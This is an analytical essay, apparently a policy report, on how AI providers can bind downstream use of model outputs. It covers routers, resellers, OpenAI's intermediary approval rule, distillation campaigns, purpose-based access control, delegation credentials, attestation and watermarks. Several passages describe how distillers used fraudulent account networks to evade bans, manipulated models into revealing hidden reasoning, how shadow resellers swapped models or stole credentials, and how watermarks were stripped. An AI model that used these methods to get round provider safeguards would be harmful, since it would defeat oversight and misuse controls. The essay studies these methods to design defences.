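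Totals like these count accounts, and one person can have several. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. The June ban would have counted as a success in any tally, but OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

Anthropic's totals also omit the details that would matter most for binding downstream use. They don't separate a teenager using a chatbot from a software firm serving 300 landlords, or show how many bans were for breaking the high-risk requirements, which include the housing rule. Most bans were probably for spam, fraud or use from unsupported regions, because automated systems can detect those. The property manager would not be counted in any of these figures. If the provider did discover the automated rejections, it could close only the router's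 or the software firm's account, which would also cut off every other landlord who used the product.

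## Cloud platforms, routers and resellers

A model provider could stop serving the property manager without cutting off other landlords if it knew which requests came from that office. Some company in the chain usually has this information. The software firm can identify its landlords, the router can identify the software firm, and a cloud platform can identify whoever pays the bill. But each has commercial or legal reasons not to share what it knows.

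### Who can see what

When a customer sends requests directly to the model provider, the provider sees the prompts, the account and payment details, the IP address, and the pattern of requests over time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have used such records to describe organised attempts to copy their models. CNAS describes how a provider sees less of this information as other companies come between it and the customer.

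When a model is offered through a cloud platform, the platform can see how customers use it, but the model provider may see little or none of that use. A commercial router sees a customer's requests to every provider, so it might be the only company able to notice that someone has split one large job among ten providers.

A business can also run routing software on its own computers, and many do so for ordinary reasons, such as switching providers when one breaks down. No outside operator then holds records connecting the requests the business sends to different providers. Each provider still knows who the business is if it uses its own accounts, but if it uses accounts bought from someone else, no intermediary can reveal the real customer. Banning the software would achieve little, because it is open source and anyone can install another copy.

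An unapproved reseller that forwards requests can read them, while one that only sells login details may see almost nothing. Both make money by hiding their customers from the company running the model, but they can't hide the prompts, because the model needs them to produce an answer.

| | Prompts | Customer's identity | Network origin | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, selling directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
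| Model provider, behind a cloud platform | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Cloud platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
| Commercial router | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across providers |
| Self-hosted router | Only the user | Only the user | Only the user | Only the user |
| Unapproved reseller | Depends on its role | Depends on its role | Depends on its role | Depends on its role |

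"Identity" here means the direct customer's identity. If a router buys from a cloud platform, the platform sees the router's account, not the software firm's.

CNAS leaves application makers out of its map because it was looking for firms that copy models, and those firms mostly want direct access. In the tenant-screening case, however, the software firm is the only company that knows the landlords' names. The router would see a screening firm sending thousands of similar requests about rental applicants, which is normal for such a firm.

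### The privacy promise

Amazon's promise not to share inputs and outputs with model providers is a major reason businesses buy models through its cloud. A hospital whose records are already stored on AWS may be willing to let AWS process its patient notes, but not want a second company to read them. A software company may worry that a model provider will launch a competing product. European customers also have a legal reason. AWS may process their personal data only on their instructions, so giving the prompts to Anthropic to check for misuse would probably need a separate justification.

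AWS can still check for misuse itself under this promise. According to its 2025 documentation on abuse detection, automated classifiers look for violations, and AWS may share anonymised figures from them with model providers. Anthropic might learn from these figures that requests for malware had risen, but it wouldn't know which customer to ban.

A cloud platform can still monitor its customers, but it has less reason to do so than the model provider, because it earns money from many models and doesn't need any particular one to stay ahead. The big American platforms even offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. CNAS adds that a platform's security, safety and sales staff may each hold part of the evidence, and that contracts can leave it unclear whether the platform or the model provider is responsible for acting on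 it.

CNAS wants companies to share signals that don't reveal what customers wrote. One such signal is a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text. Identical texts produce identical hashes, but nobody can simply reverse the calculation to recover the text. If AWS and OpenAI both received the same unusual prompt thousands of times, they could find out by comparing hashes. Technology companies already do something similar with terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have begun sharing information about distillation through it, and CNAS wants the forum to admit routers for this purpose.

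American companies are unsure how much information they may legally share. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but the scope of that exception isn't settled. Competing companies that exchange information also worry about antitrust law. CNAS asks the Department of Justice and the FTC to issue guidance that would permit narrow sharing.

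This seems a sensible compromise for detecting bulk copying, which often relies on templates. But a short or predictable prompt is easy to guess, and the guess can be checked against the hash. A mistaken warning could also lock an innocent firm out of every major provider at once. The approach would also miss the property manager, whose prompts each describe a different applicant.

### What cloud platforms ask customers

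Cloud platforms collect some statements of purpose. In autumn 2025 AWS opened most of the models on Bedrock, its AI service, to all accounts by default, but it kept a form for first-time users of Claude because Anthropic requires one. The form asks customers to describe their business, their intended users and what they plan to do. One form can cover all of an organisation's accounts, and customers get access as soon as they submit it.

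The form therefore works more like the reason field in a licence-plate search than like OpenAI's old application review. A large company might use Claude for translation, customer service and tenant screening under one description, written by the first employee to fill in the form. The description could still be useful later if somebody compared it with the company's requests. AWS has those requests, but its promise prevents it from giving them to Anthropic.

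Microsoft once made businesses apply before they could use OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. It later dropped this requirement for most models, but kept an application process for customers who want looser content filters, or who don't want Microsoft to store their prompts and have staff review suspicious ones. A hospital may have good reasons to ask Microsoft not to store its prompts. But if Microsoft agrees, it has to rely much more on what the hospital said in its application, because it no longer keeps the prompts that might contradict the application.

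The platforms also impose their own policy terms. AWS customers who use Claude, for example, must follow Amazon's rules on acceptable use and responsible AI as well as Anthropic's policy.

### OpenAI's approval rule

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" and any other service that lets third parties use its models directly. Routers clearly fall under this rule. OpenAI announced the rule on 21 October, the same day it published a post listed on its *Safety* news page as "Broad access through consistent standards".

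Partners must maintain safeguards that match OpenAI's, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the fullest account of these duties and compares the rule to an imperial court pardoning bandits and hiring them.

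The duty to match safeguards follows from a distinction in OpenAI's announcement. Some protections, such as training to refuse certain requests, are part of the model and work wherever it runs. Others depend on systems and people that watch for suspicious traffic and review possible abuse. These are much weaker when a router puts thousands of customers behind one account, so OpenAI now expects the router to provide its own.

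The duty to investigate changes the situation CNAS described in June, when routers held the evidence but did not have to use it. OpenRouter serves more than five million developers, according to an investor's report cited by 虎嗅网. OpenAI can examine OpenRouter in detail but could never examine all of those developers itself. Correspondent banks divide the work similarly.

虎嗅网 takes coordinated enforcement to mean that someone banned by one router should also lose access through others. This would prevent banned users from switching routers, but only if the routers could recognise the same person under a different account.

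### Telling end users apart without their names

OpenAI also lets its customers send a pseudonymous "SafetyID" for each end user, so that OpenAI can tell users apart in an investigation without learning who they are. If a router has one bad customer, OpenAI can act against only that customer.

This could solve much of the problem with the property manager if the identifiers extended to each landlord. The software firm would assign them, and the router would pass the landlord's identifier along with each request. If OpenAI learned that a landlord was rejecting people automatically, it could block that landlord's identifier without cutting off the other 299. The software firm wouldn't have to reveal its customer list.

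A pseudonym is much weaker than the named disclosure that US credit reporting law requires of resellers. OpenAI can't check a pseudonym against a company register or tell whether the router has given a banned customer a new one. If each router creates its own identifiers, the same person will have a different one on every service, so the identifiers alone aren't enough to enforce a ban across services.

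One router launched in May 2026 lets people sign up and pay anonymously, and had more than two million users by July. 虎嗅网 thinks this anonymity is completely incompatible with OpenAI's rule, so the service must either change or give up OpenAI's models. That may be too strong, because a router can investigate and close an anonymous account, and the SafetyID system doesn't ask for a name either. But the router would struggle to keep the same person from coming back, and OpenAI may refuse to approve it for that reason.

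虎嗅网 also suspects that OpenAI is approving routers instead of banning them because it wants their customers and wants the routers to pay for much of the checking. This is speculation, though both motives are plausible. The commentary predicts that the rule will protect the largest routers from smaller competitors, which is likely if routers need an investigations team to be approved.

OpenAI said it would base its decisions on documented conduct and risk, apply them consistently and proportionately, and reconsider a restriction if the intermediary changed its behaviour or improved its safeguards. OpenAI gave no details of how this would work, according to 虎嗅网. A router with a bad record therefore has a reason to improve but no published standard to meet.

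The rule's wording seems to cover routers that get OpenAI's models through a cloud platform as well as those that buy directly. OpenAI would have more trouble finding the routers that use a platform, because it might not see their traffic, though the platform would. OpenAI has also said that existing agreements, and any permissions in them, still apply, so the large cloud platforms may already have whatever approval they need.

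### Why applications are exempt

A company doesn't need approval just because its product uses an OpenAI model for some feature. OpenAI hasn't explained the exemption in its policy, but there are good reasons for it. An application maker usually decides what the model will do and limits what users can ask of it, while a router will carry almost any request. There are also far more applications to review than in 2022, when OpenAI last tried to review them.

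EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out that the exemption applies only to the approval rule. An application maker still has to follow the rest of the usage policies, including the rule on housing decisions.

The policy doesn't define direct access, so some products will be hard to classify. For example, a company might sell a chat program that offers a menu of models and adds one sentence of instructions to each question it forwards. Its customers can ask nearly anything, as they could through a router, but the company can argue that the model only powers its chat feature. The policy says approval isn't necessary "solely because" an application uses a model, so OpenAI could still require approval for a product like this.

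The tenant-screening product is an easier case but a more worrying one. It gives landlords scores and reasons, not access to the model, so the software firm is exempt. OpenAI would review the router, which doesn't know about the property manager, but not the software firm, which built the setting for automatic rejections. The rule makes the router monitor the software firm's requests, but those wouldn't reveal the automatic rejections.

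Nor does the approval rule reach the data buyer, who obtains old outputs and needs no access to a model.

### Resellers that nobody approved

Shadow APIs operate outside all of these arrangements. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines them as services that sell access with their own credentials, don't document where it comes from, and get around providers' regional restrictions. This definition excludes OpenRouter, the cloud platforms, and routing software that people run with their own accounts.

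The researchers began with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. They found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with any new addresses until no more appeared. In total, they found 17 services and 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

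Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where some American models aren't officially available, and many were presumably trying to do ordinary research. Zhang and colleagues don't treat these researchers' use of shadow APIs as misconduct in itself. The restrictions create much of the demand for shadow APIs, so a provider that closes one is likely to cut off many students along with anyone copying its model.

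Fifteen of the 17 services didn't make clear who operated them, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time of writing. Asking such an operator to certify who its customers are would be pointless, because a provider wouldn't know whom to hold responsible if the certification were false.

### Buyers can't verify the model either

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether buyers got the model they had paid for. They tested eight models at each of three of the 17 services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests for a particular model). They fingerprinted each endpoint by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with the typical answers of known models.

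Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Harmfulness scores also varied by endpoint, ranging from somewhat lower than the official model's to nearly twice as high.

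Poor answers don't prove that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, because overloaded servers or extra filters could also cause them. The researchers infer a substitution only if the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they accept that even this inference is probabilistic. They also limit these results to the three services they tested. 虎嗅网 goes beyond the evidence when it uses the audit to suggest that routers in general make models less capable.

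These substitutions undermine usage policies as well as research papers. A clinic may pay a reseller for a model whose provider requires certain precautions with medical advice, but get answers from a different provider's model with different rules. If a patient complains, the provider named on the invoice will have no record of the request because it never received it. A chain of attestation would therefore need customers to vouch for their use and each supplier to vouch for the model.

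Buyers risk malicious code and theft as well as bad answers. 虎嗅网 describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid and 400 free services that relay requests to models. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Most of the 428 did none of these things, but customers can't easily tell which ones are honest.

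Nobody has a good estimate of the whole market. CNAS scanned the internet for the open-source software that many resellers use and found it concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also found that the leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. That is a lot of sales for a product Anthropic doesn't sell in China, but the figure doesn't show how many buyers wanted to train a model. One large operator lists closed accounts among its ordinary expenses, so bans evidently raise its costs without putting it out of business.

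### Copying a model through its answers

Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that help customers do it with permission. The dispute is over companies that break another firm's terms by using its model to train a competing one.

A developer training a weaker model can use a stronger one to write training examples or remove errors from existing data. The developer can also try to obtain the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which American companies often hide, or have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work so that the weaker model learns which approaches succeed. Grading may require only a score for each attempt, which looks much like the output of any automated grading tool.

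In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a small business could easily produce in its normal work, so only someone who could connect the accounts could see the campaigns.

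The people behind these accounts had made that difficult. According to CNAS, a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. But they couldn't hide everything. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

A certification would probably not have stopped any of this, since anyone willing to open 24,000 fraudulent accounts would also sign a false statement for each one. Identity checks might have helped more, because OpenAI limits the reuse of an identity document and a network of that size would need a great many documents. But the network could avoid that requirement if it could send its requests through a few verified businesses that didn't check their own customers. OpenAI's approval rule is meant to deal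 with such businesses, but it applies only if they count as intermediaries rather than applications.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The activity began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

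OpenAI responded partly by changing the models. In its own tests, attacks of this kind succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). This protection works no matter who sends the request or which router carries it, a great advantage over any system of promises. But it protects only the hidden reasoning, so a company can still train on the ordinary answers, which the provider has to show its customers.

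The US government has taken the companies' side. A White House memorandum in April described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China. The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms" reports that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A router can check its customer list against these names, but a company that wants to avoid notice is unlikely to sign up under its own name.

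### How much distillation matters

Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

CNAS believes the gains are large. It argues that Chinese AI companies compete too fiercely to spend so much effort on something that doesn't work. That is reasonable, but a technique can be worth the effort without being the main cause of a company's success. CNAS also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that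 DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to refine its R1 model.

CNAS says that each company's share would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude" even if the three had divided the tokens among themselves. An equal division would give each company roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as R1's examples. But DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges, so at the same number of tokens per exchange it would have obtained roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, fewer than it used for R1. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which made about 80% of the exchanges. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and a few well-chosen answers may be more useful than many ordinary ones.

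A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. No outsider has the model or the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied programming skills or because they put more work into programming because customers pay for it. Epoch AI has tested some openly distilled models and found real improvements on particular benchmarks, so the technique works, but it is unknown how much of China's progress it explains.

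How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much time distillation saves a competitor. If it saves a few weeks, collecting identity documents from millions of ordinary developers to prevent it would be hard to justify, but if it saves a year, providers and governments will probably accept considerable inconvenience for honest customers. Either way, the checks have to work before the copying is complete, because once a developer has trained a model on Claude's answers and published the weights, other companies can distil from that model without sending requests to Anthropic, a cloud platform or a router.

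## Software that ties information to a purpose

A provider can't recall an answer once someone has copied it, but it might attach conditions that the recipient's software must enforce. Computer scientists have worked on this for more than twenty years, mostly to protect personal data. Their basic method is purpose-based access control. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes, each request includes a purpose, and the system releases the data only if that purpose is on the list.

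### Databases that ask why

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) sketched an early design at IBM, named after the physicians' oath, in which the database stores each record with the purposes it may be used for. In the paper's example, Alice lets an online bookseller use her details only to complete a purchase, so her order carries that single purpose and the database deletes it after a month. Bob also agrees to recommendations, so his order carries both purposes. A program that builds recommendations tags its query with that purpose and retrieves Bob's books but not Alice's.

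Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee, wants to steal customers' details. She can label a query "purchase", but the database still blocks her from reading credit card numbers, because only the charging program may read those for that purpose. It has to let her read email addresses, because her job requires them. In Agrawal and colleagues' design, the database therefore also compares each query with the usual pattern for that user and purpose. If customer service normally looks at fewer than 1,000 records a day, a query for every registered customer would stand out.

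A software firm could protect its tenant scores this way. Each score would carry the purpose "rental decision", and an employee who ran a query tagged "data sale" would get nothing. The design protects a company from misuse by its staff, but here the managers want the sale, and they can add "data sale" to the list of allowed purposes.

Other researchers have tried to attach the rules to the data. *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)* (2019) describes a machine-readable format in which each rule gives the type of data, who may receive it and under what conditions, the allowed purposes, a deletion date and any permitted onward transfers. For example, a tenant score could come with a rule that only the named landlord may receive it, use it for one rental decision and keep it for 30 days.

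A computer can easily compare two such rules, but it doesn't interpret the words in them. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticizes most systems for treating a purpose as just a label. If one company uses "screening" for a human decision and another uses it for an automatic one, the labels match and the software doesn't detect the difference. According to *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026), Byun and Li partly addressed this by arranging purposes in hierarchies, so that permission for a broad purpose can cover narrower ones. Someone still has to decide which activities belong under each purpose.

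An older web standard, P3P, let sites publish their privacy practices in machine-readable form. Critics objected that nothing made the sites follow the practices they published. A rule attached to a tenant score has the same weakness, because it works only in software written to enforce it. The data buyer can open the file in an ordinary spreadsheet program and delete the column containing the rule.

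### What it means to act for a purpose

These systems assume that somebody has labelled each action with the right purpose. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) asked how an auditor could work out the purpose from the action itself. They answered that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a good plan for achieving that purpose, in which every step contributes something.

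In the paper's example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice for further analysis. The physician owns the practice and earns a fee, but says the purpose was treatment. In the model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

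If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ. Sending it away first adds a step, which reduces the value of the same diagnosis to 12γ². With γ at 0.9, that is 9.72 points instead of 10.8. Nobody planning only for treatment would choose the lower value, so if the log contains "clear X-ray, sent to practice, diagnosed", the physician's claim is false.

Suppose the log instead reads "unclear X-ray, sent to practice, diagnosed". A physician planning for treatment would do this, but one who wanted the fee could have left the same entries. In general, let L be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and T the set of behaviours that someone planning for the stated purpose might show. If L and T have nothing in common, the stated purpose is false. If they overlap, it may be true, but so may other purposes. Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically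 impossible" for this reason.

More records would help. A physician who refers patients only when necessary should refer about one X-ray in ten, so 60 referrals out of 100 would be hard to explain.

The property manager's log works similarly. Suppose the manager has certified that a leasing agent reviews every application, and the screening product records when anyone opens a file. One applicant's score arrives at 2:14 in the morning, and the rejection letter goes out a second later, before anyone has opened the file. No plan that includes a human review would produce that entry. For another applicant, the agent opens the file at 10:05 and the letter goes out at 10:09. The agent may have read the reasons carefully or not at all, and the log would look the same either way.

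The type of rule also affects what a log can prove. Credit reporting law permits only the purposes it lists, so a log that fits none of them proves a violation. A usage policy instead prohibits certain purposes. The customer is innocent if nobody pursuing the forbidden purpose would have produced the log. Otherwise the log alone proves nothing, because the customer may have done the same thing for a permitted reason. An auditor can still investigate cases that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

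This kind of audit depends on the auditor's model of the situation. If that model left out a good medical reason for a second opinion on a clear X-ray, the auditor would find an honest physician at fault. The tenant-screening case has a more basic obstacle because the log belongs to the software firm or the manager, and the AI provider's own records end when it sends the answer.

### Meta's labels

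Meta has built purpose limits into its systems on a very large scale using Policy Zones, a technology that is part of what it calls Privacy Aware Infrastructure (Meta, 2024). Engineers label data when it enters the company, and a central configuration lists the purposes each label allows. Software then checks every place the data goes.

Meta (2025) gives the example of information about messages, such as delivery times, which it uses to detect spam. Suppose an engineer writes a program that reads a table labelled MESSAGING_DATA and saves each user's daily message count in a new table. Before the program runs, a parser works out which tables it reads and writes. A policy service then checks that the purpose is allowed and that the new table has the same label. If both checks pass, the service issues a cryptographically signed token, which the data warehouse checks before granting access. The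 central rule is that new data must be at least as restricted as the data it came from.

The same rule covers AI training, so a model trained on labelled data inherits the label, as do any temporary files the training creates. *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how Meta extended the tracking to its AI glasses, recording which model received a user's question and what it answered. A training job that uses protected data from the glasses starts only if every data set in it is permitted for that purpose.

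When Meta introduces a new rule, the software at first only logs violations, because blocking them immediately could break working products. Engineers go through the violations one by one, labeling the destination if the use is allowed and blocking the use if it isn't. They can also mark a flow as harmless if a program touches protected data without passing any of it on. Meta then switches to enforcement, and the software blocks any new flow that breaks the rule.

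Marking flows as harmless is a weak point, though Meta could hardly do without it. Any contact with protected data normally spreads the label, so over time a great deal of data can carry labels it doesn't need. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists this "label creep" among the main design problems. Meta lets engineers remove a label under separate safeguards, such as expert review or a technique that hides individuals in statistics. The system therefore enforces a purpose automatically until somebody has to judge whether the data is still sensitive.

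Meta reports checking tens of millions of data flows a day, but that figure doesn't show how often the checks miss something. The parser can't follow the way some programs are written, so for those Meta keeps the data in separate stores instead.

Policy Zones works because Meta controls the machines at both ends of every flow. Meta spent years putting the checking library into its major systems, in several programming languages. Meeting a single complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Meta can order its engineers to do this work, but a model provider can't order a software firm to rebuild its database, let alone a data buyer it has never heard of. A software firm that built its own version could stop a careless employee from exporting scores, but the labels would have no effect once the firm deliberately exported the scores to a spreadsheet.

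### Credentials that can only shrink

Software can control requests between companies more easily than it can control data. A credential can specify what its holder may request, and some credentials let the holder pass on a narrower version without contacting the issuer.

*CAPMAS* (2026) explains how macaroons do this with a chain of signatures. The issuer combines a secret with an identifier to compute a signature, s₀. A holder can add the restriction "housing only" by combining s₀ with those words to get s₁, then passing on s₁ without s₀. The next holder can add "Ohio only" to get s₂. The calculation can't practically be reversed, so nobody who has only s₂ can recover s₁ and drop the Ohio restriction. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recompute the whole chain to check it. A newer format called Biscuit uses public keys, so other parties can check the chain too.

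AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, have made such credentials popular because one agent often hands part of its work to another. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a credential format that lists which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Each holder can sign a narrower credential for the next, and the service that receives the last one checks the whole chain without contacting the issuer. The service also checks that the sender holds the right cryptographic key, so a stolen credential is useless without that key. *AGENTCAP* (2026) similarly treats a request for wider authority as malformed, so the request is never considered for approval.

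A model provider could give a router a credential of this kind. The router would narrow it to tenant screening for the software firm, and the firm would narrow it again to one property manager in Ohio. If the service could tell tenant screening from job screening by the inputs, the manager could not use the credential to screen job applicants. The credential could also carry the manager's pseudonymous identifier.

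Niyikiza acknowledges that the format can't detect a dishonest issuer or a service that skips the checks, and that it doesn't restrict how often or why an agent uses a permission. The format doesn't cover cancellation and relies instead on credentials that expire quickly, whereas *AGENTCAP* checks at every link whether someone has cancelled the permission.

Restrictions can also be lost when software converts a user's instruction into permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The system issues a credential that only permits sending mail, so the mail service would accept it even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. Likewise, "score applicants for a person to review" could easily become "score applicants" by the time it reached the model provider. A July draft by Kasselman (2026) on how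 agents should obtain permission leaves out of scope how to turn a task into a list of permissions.

Most of this work is unfinished. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, expanded one working group's remit to cover agents acting for users. Several dozen individual proposals now address parts of the problem, according to the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). One of them, by Diaconu (2026), would let agents carry signed statements of their permissions between organisations with no prior arrangement.

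*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) finds that no widely deployed mechanism lets one company independently check such a chain from another while also supporting cancellation and a joint audit trail. The paper also separates obtaining a company's cryptographic key, which software can handle, from establishing that the key belongs to a real company, which software can't fully do. Somebody has to establish that link at the start, because fraudsters like ChoicePoint's could have signed their applications with valid keys.

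One of Reece's requirements, that some actions need fresh, signed approval from an accountable person, would suit the housing rule. Each approval would apply only to that exact action, and no intermediary could remove the requirement. If a separate mailing service refused to send a rejection without such an approval, the property manager could no longer fully automate the letters. But the manager might bypass the service by using an ordinary printer, and a leasing agent can sign 50 approvals without reading any of them.

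As Zhou and Zhang point out, cancelling access can't recall information already delivered, and the data buyer never has to show a credential.

### Hardware that reports its software

Remote attestation lets a provider check what program a distant computer is running before sending it data. It relies on a key built into the computer's processor. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a short code from the program's contents and signs it with the key. The provider compares this code with the one for a version it has approved, and sends data only if they match. Because any change to the program changes the code, an altered version would fail this check. The processor can also keep the program's memory encrypted, so that the computer's owner can't simply read it.

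Such software could extend Meta's kind of control to a machine that another company owns. A provider could require the software firm to run an approved screening program, and could encrypt each answer so that only this program could read it. The program could block bulk exports of scores or withhold a rejection until someone had opened the file. The software firm would have to let the provider inspect its product and approve every update, which few firms would welcome for the sake of a housing rule.

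Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is well designed. It also depends on the processor's key staying secret. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needed physical access to the machine, which is hard for an outside criminal to get but easy for a company that has its own servers.

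Even with perfect hardware, the protection ends once the score is displayed on a screen. A leasing agent has to be able to read the score, and anyone who can read it can copy it.

### Marks and records on the output

A watermark is a hidden pattern in an output that software can detect later. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A 200-word passage from another source should contain about 100 favoured words. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations higher and would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such passages.

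Text watermarks work in ordinary use. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it had tested its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Watermarks are harder to detect after editing. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that after people thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could both remove and forge several leading watermarks more than 80% of the time for under $50, so a watermark is weak evidence against anyone with a reason to dispute it.

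A tenant score of 62 is far too short to contain a watermark. The paragraph of reasons might contain a faint one, and the data buyer's spreadsheet has thousands of these paragraphs, so a provider that obtained the spreadsheet could probably recognise its own model's writing. This wouldn't show whether the sale was allowed, and it wouldn't identify the customer who sold the text unless the provider had used a different key for each customer.

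If the buyer trained a model on the paragraphs, traces of the watermark might persist in it. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was marked, provided they could examine the new model's weights. This could help a provider investigate distillation, but it would help less if the buyer kept the model private or trained it only on the numerical scores.

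Provenance records take a more open approach. Content Credentials, the best-known standard, attach to a file a signed record of what made it and how people have edited it. Changing the record invalidates the signature, but people can easily remove the whole record, and often do so by accident. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. Text loses its record even more easily, because copying a paragraph into a spreadsheet doesn't copy the record attached to the original file.

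The 2002 database design also included a cruder method that might catch the software firm more reliably. Agrawal and colleagues suggested adding invented customers to a database, with email addresses that an outside monitor watches. A message to one of those addresses means someone has leaked the list. A provider could similarly submit a few invented rental applicants through a cooperating landlord and see who contacts them. This would work even if the paragraphs were reworded, as long as the contact details stayed attached. But it would detect misuse only if the buyer contacted the applicants or sold their details to someone who did, so it would miss a buyer that only trained a model on the scores.

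## A chain of attestation for model access, and how much it would leak

Invented applicants might show that the software firm had leaked its scores, but somebody would still need the power to punish it. Credit reporting law provides such a power, and banking rules provide ways to check customers and to divide the checking between firms. A scheme for AI outputs could combine these parts, but nobody has enacted that combination. Most of the parts have failed somewhere on their own, so it matters how much would get past all of them together.

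### The parts put together

A legislature or regulator would start by writing a short, closed list of sensitive purposes. The list might include decisions about people's housing, jobs, credit and insurance; surveillance of individuals; and security or biology work that needs a model with looser safeguards. Anyone using a model for a listed purpose would have to certify that purpose. Someone using it to translate menus would only have to follow the provider's usage policy.

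The list has to be short because somebody must check the certifications. If every customer had to describe every use, the certification would resemble the form that AWS gives first-time users of Claude, who get access as soon as they submit it. But a short list also leaves a gap, because a customer can omit a sensitive purpose, so the scheme would put a duty on application makers too. For example, a firm that advertises its product to landlords could hardly deny that the product was for screening tenants.

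The end user would certify its identity, its purpose and a few facts that can be checked against its later behaviour, such as how many decisions it expects to make each month. The application maker would verify these statements, then attach a pseudonymous identifier and the purpose to each request it sends up the chain. The law could let an auditor or regulator demand the name of the end user to whom an identifier belongs.

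Every intermediary would also certify each year that it had checked its customers, and report how many it had refused and how many it could not verify. It could rely on another firm's checks but would remain responsible for them, as under the international banking standard. Auditors chosen by lot would test a random sample of intermediaries and end users.

A statute would make false certifications punishable. It would also forbid anyone, including people who had never signed anything, from obtaining or using outputs for a listed purpose without certifying that purpose.

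### The tenant-screening case under the scheme

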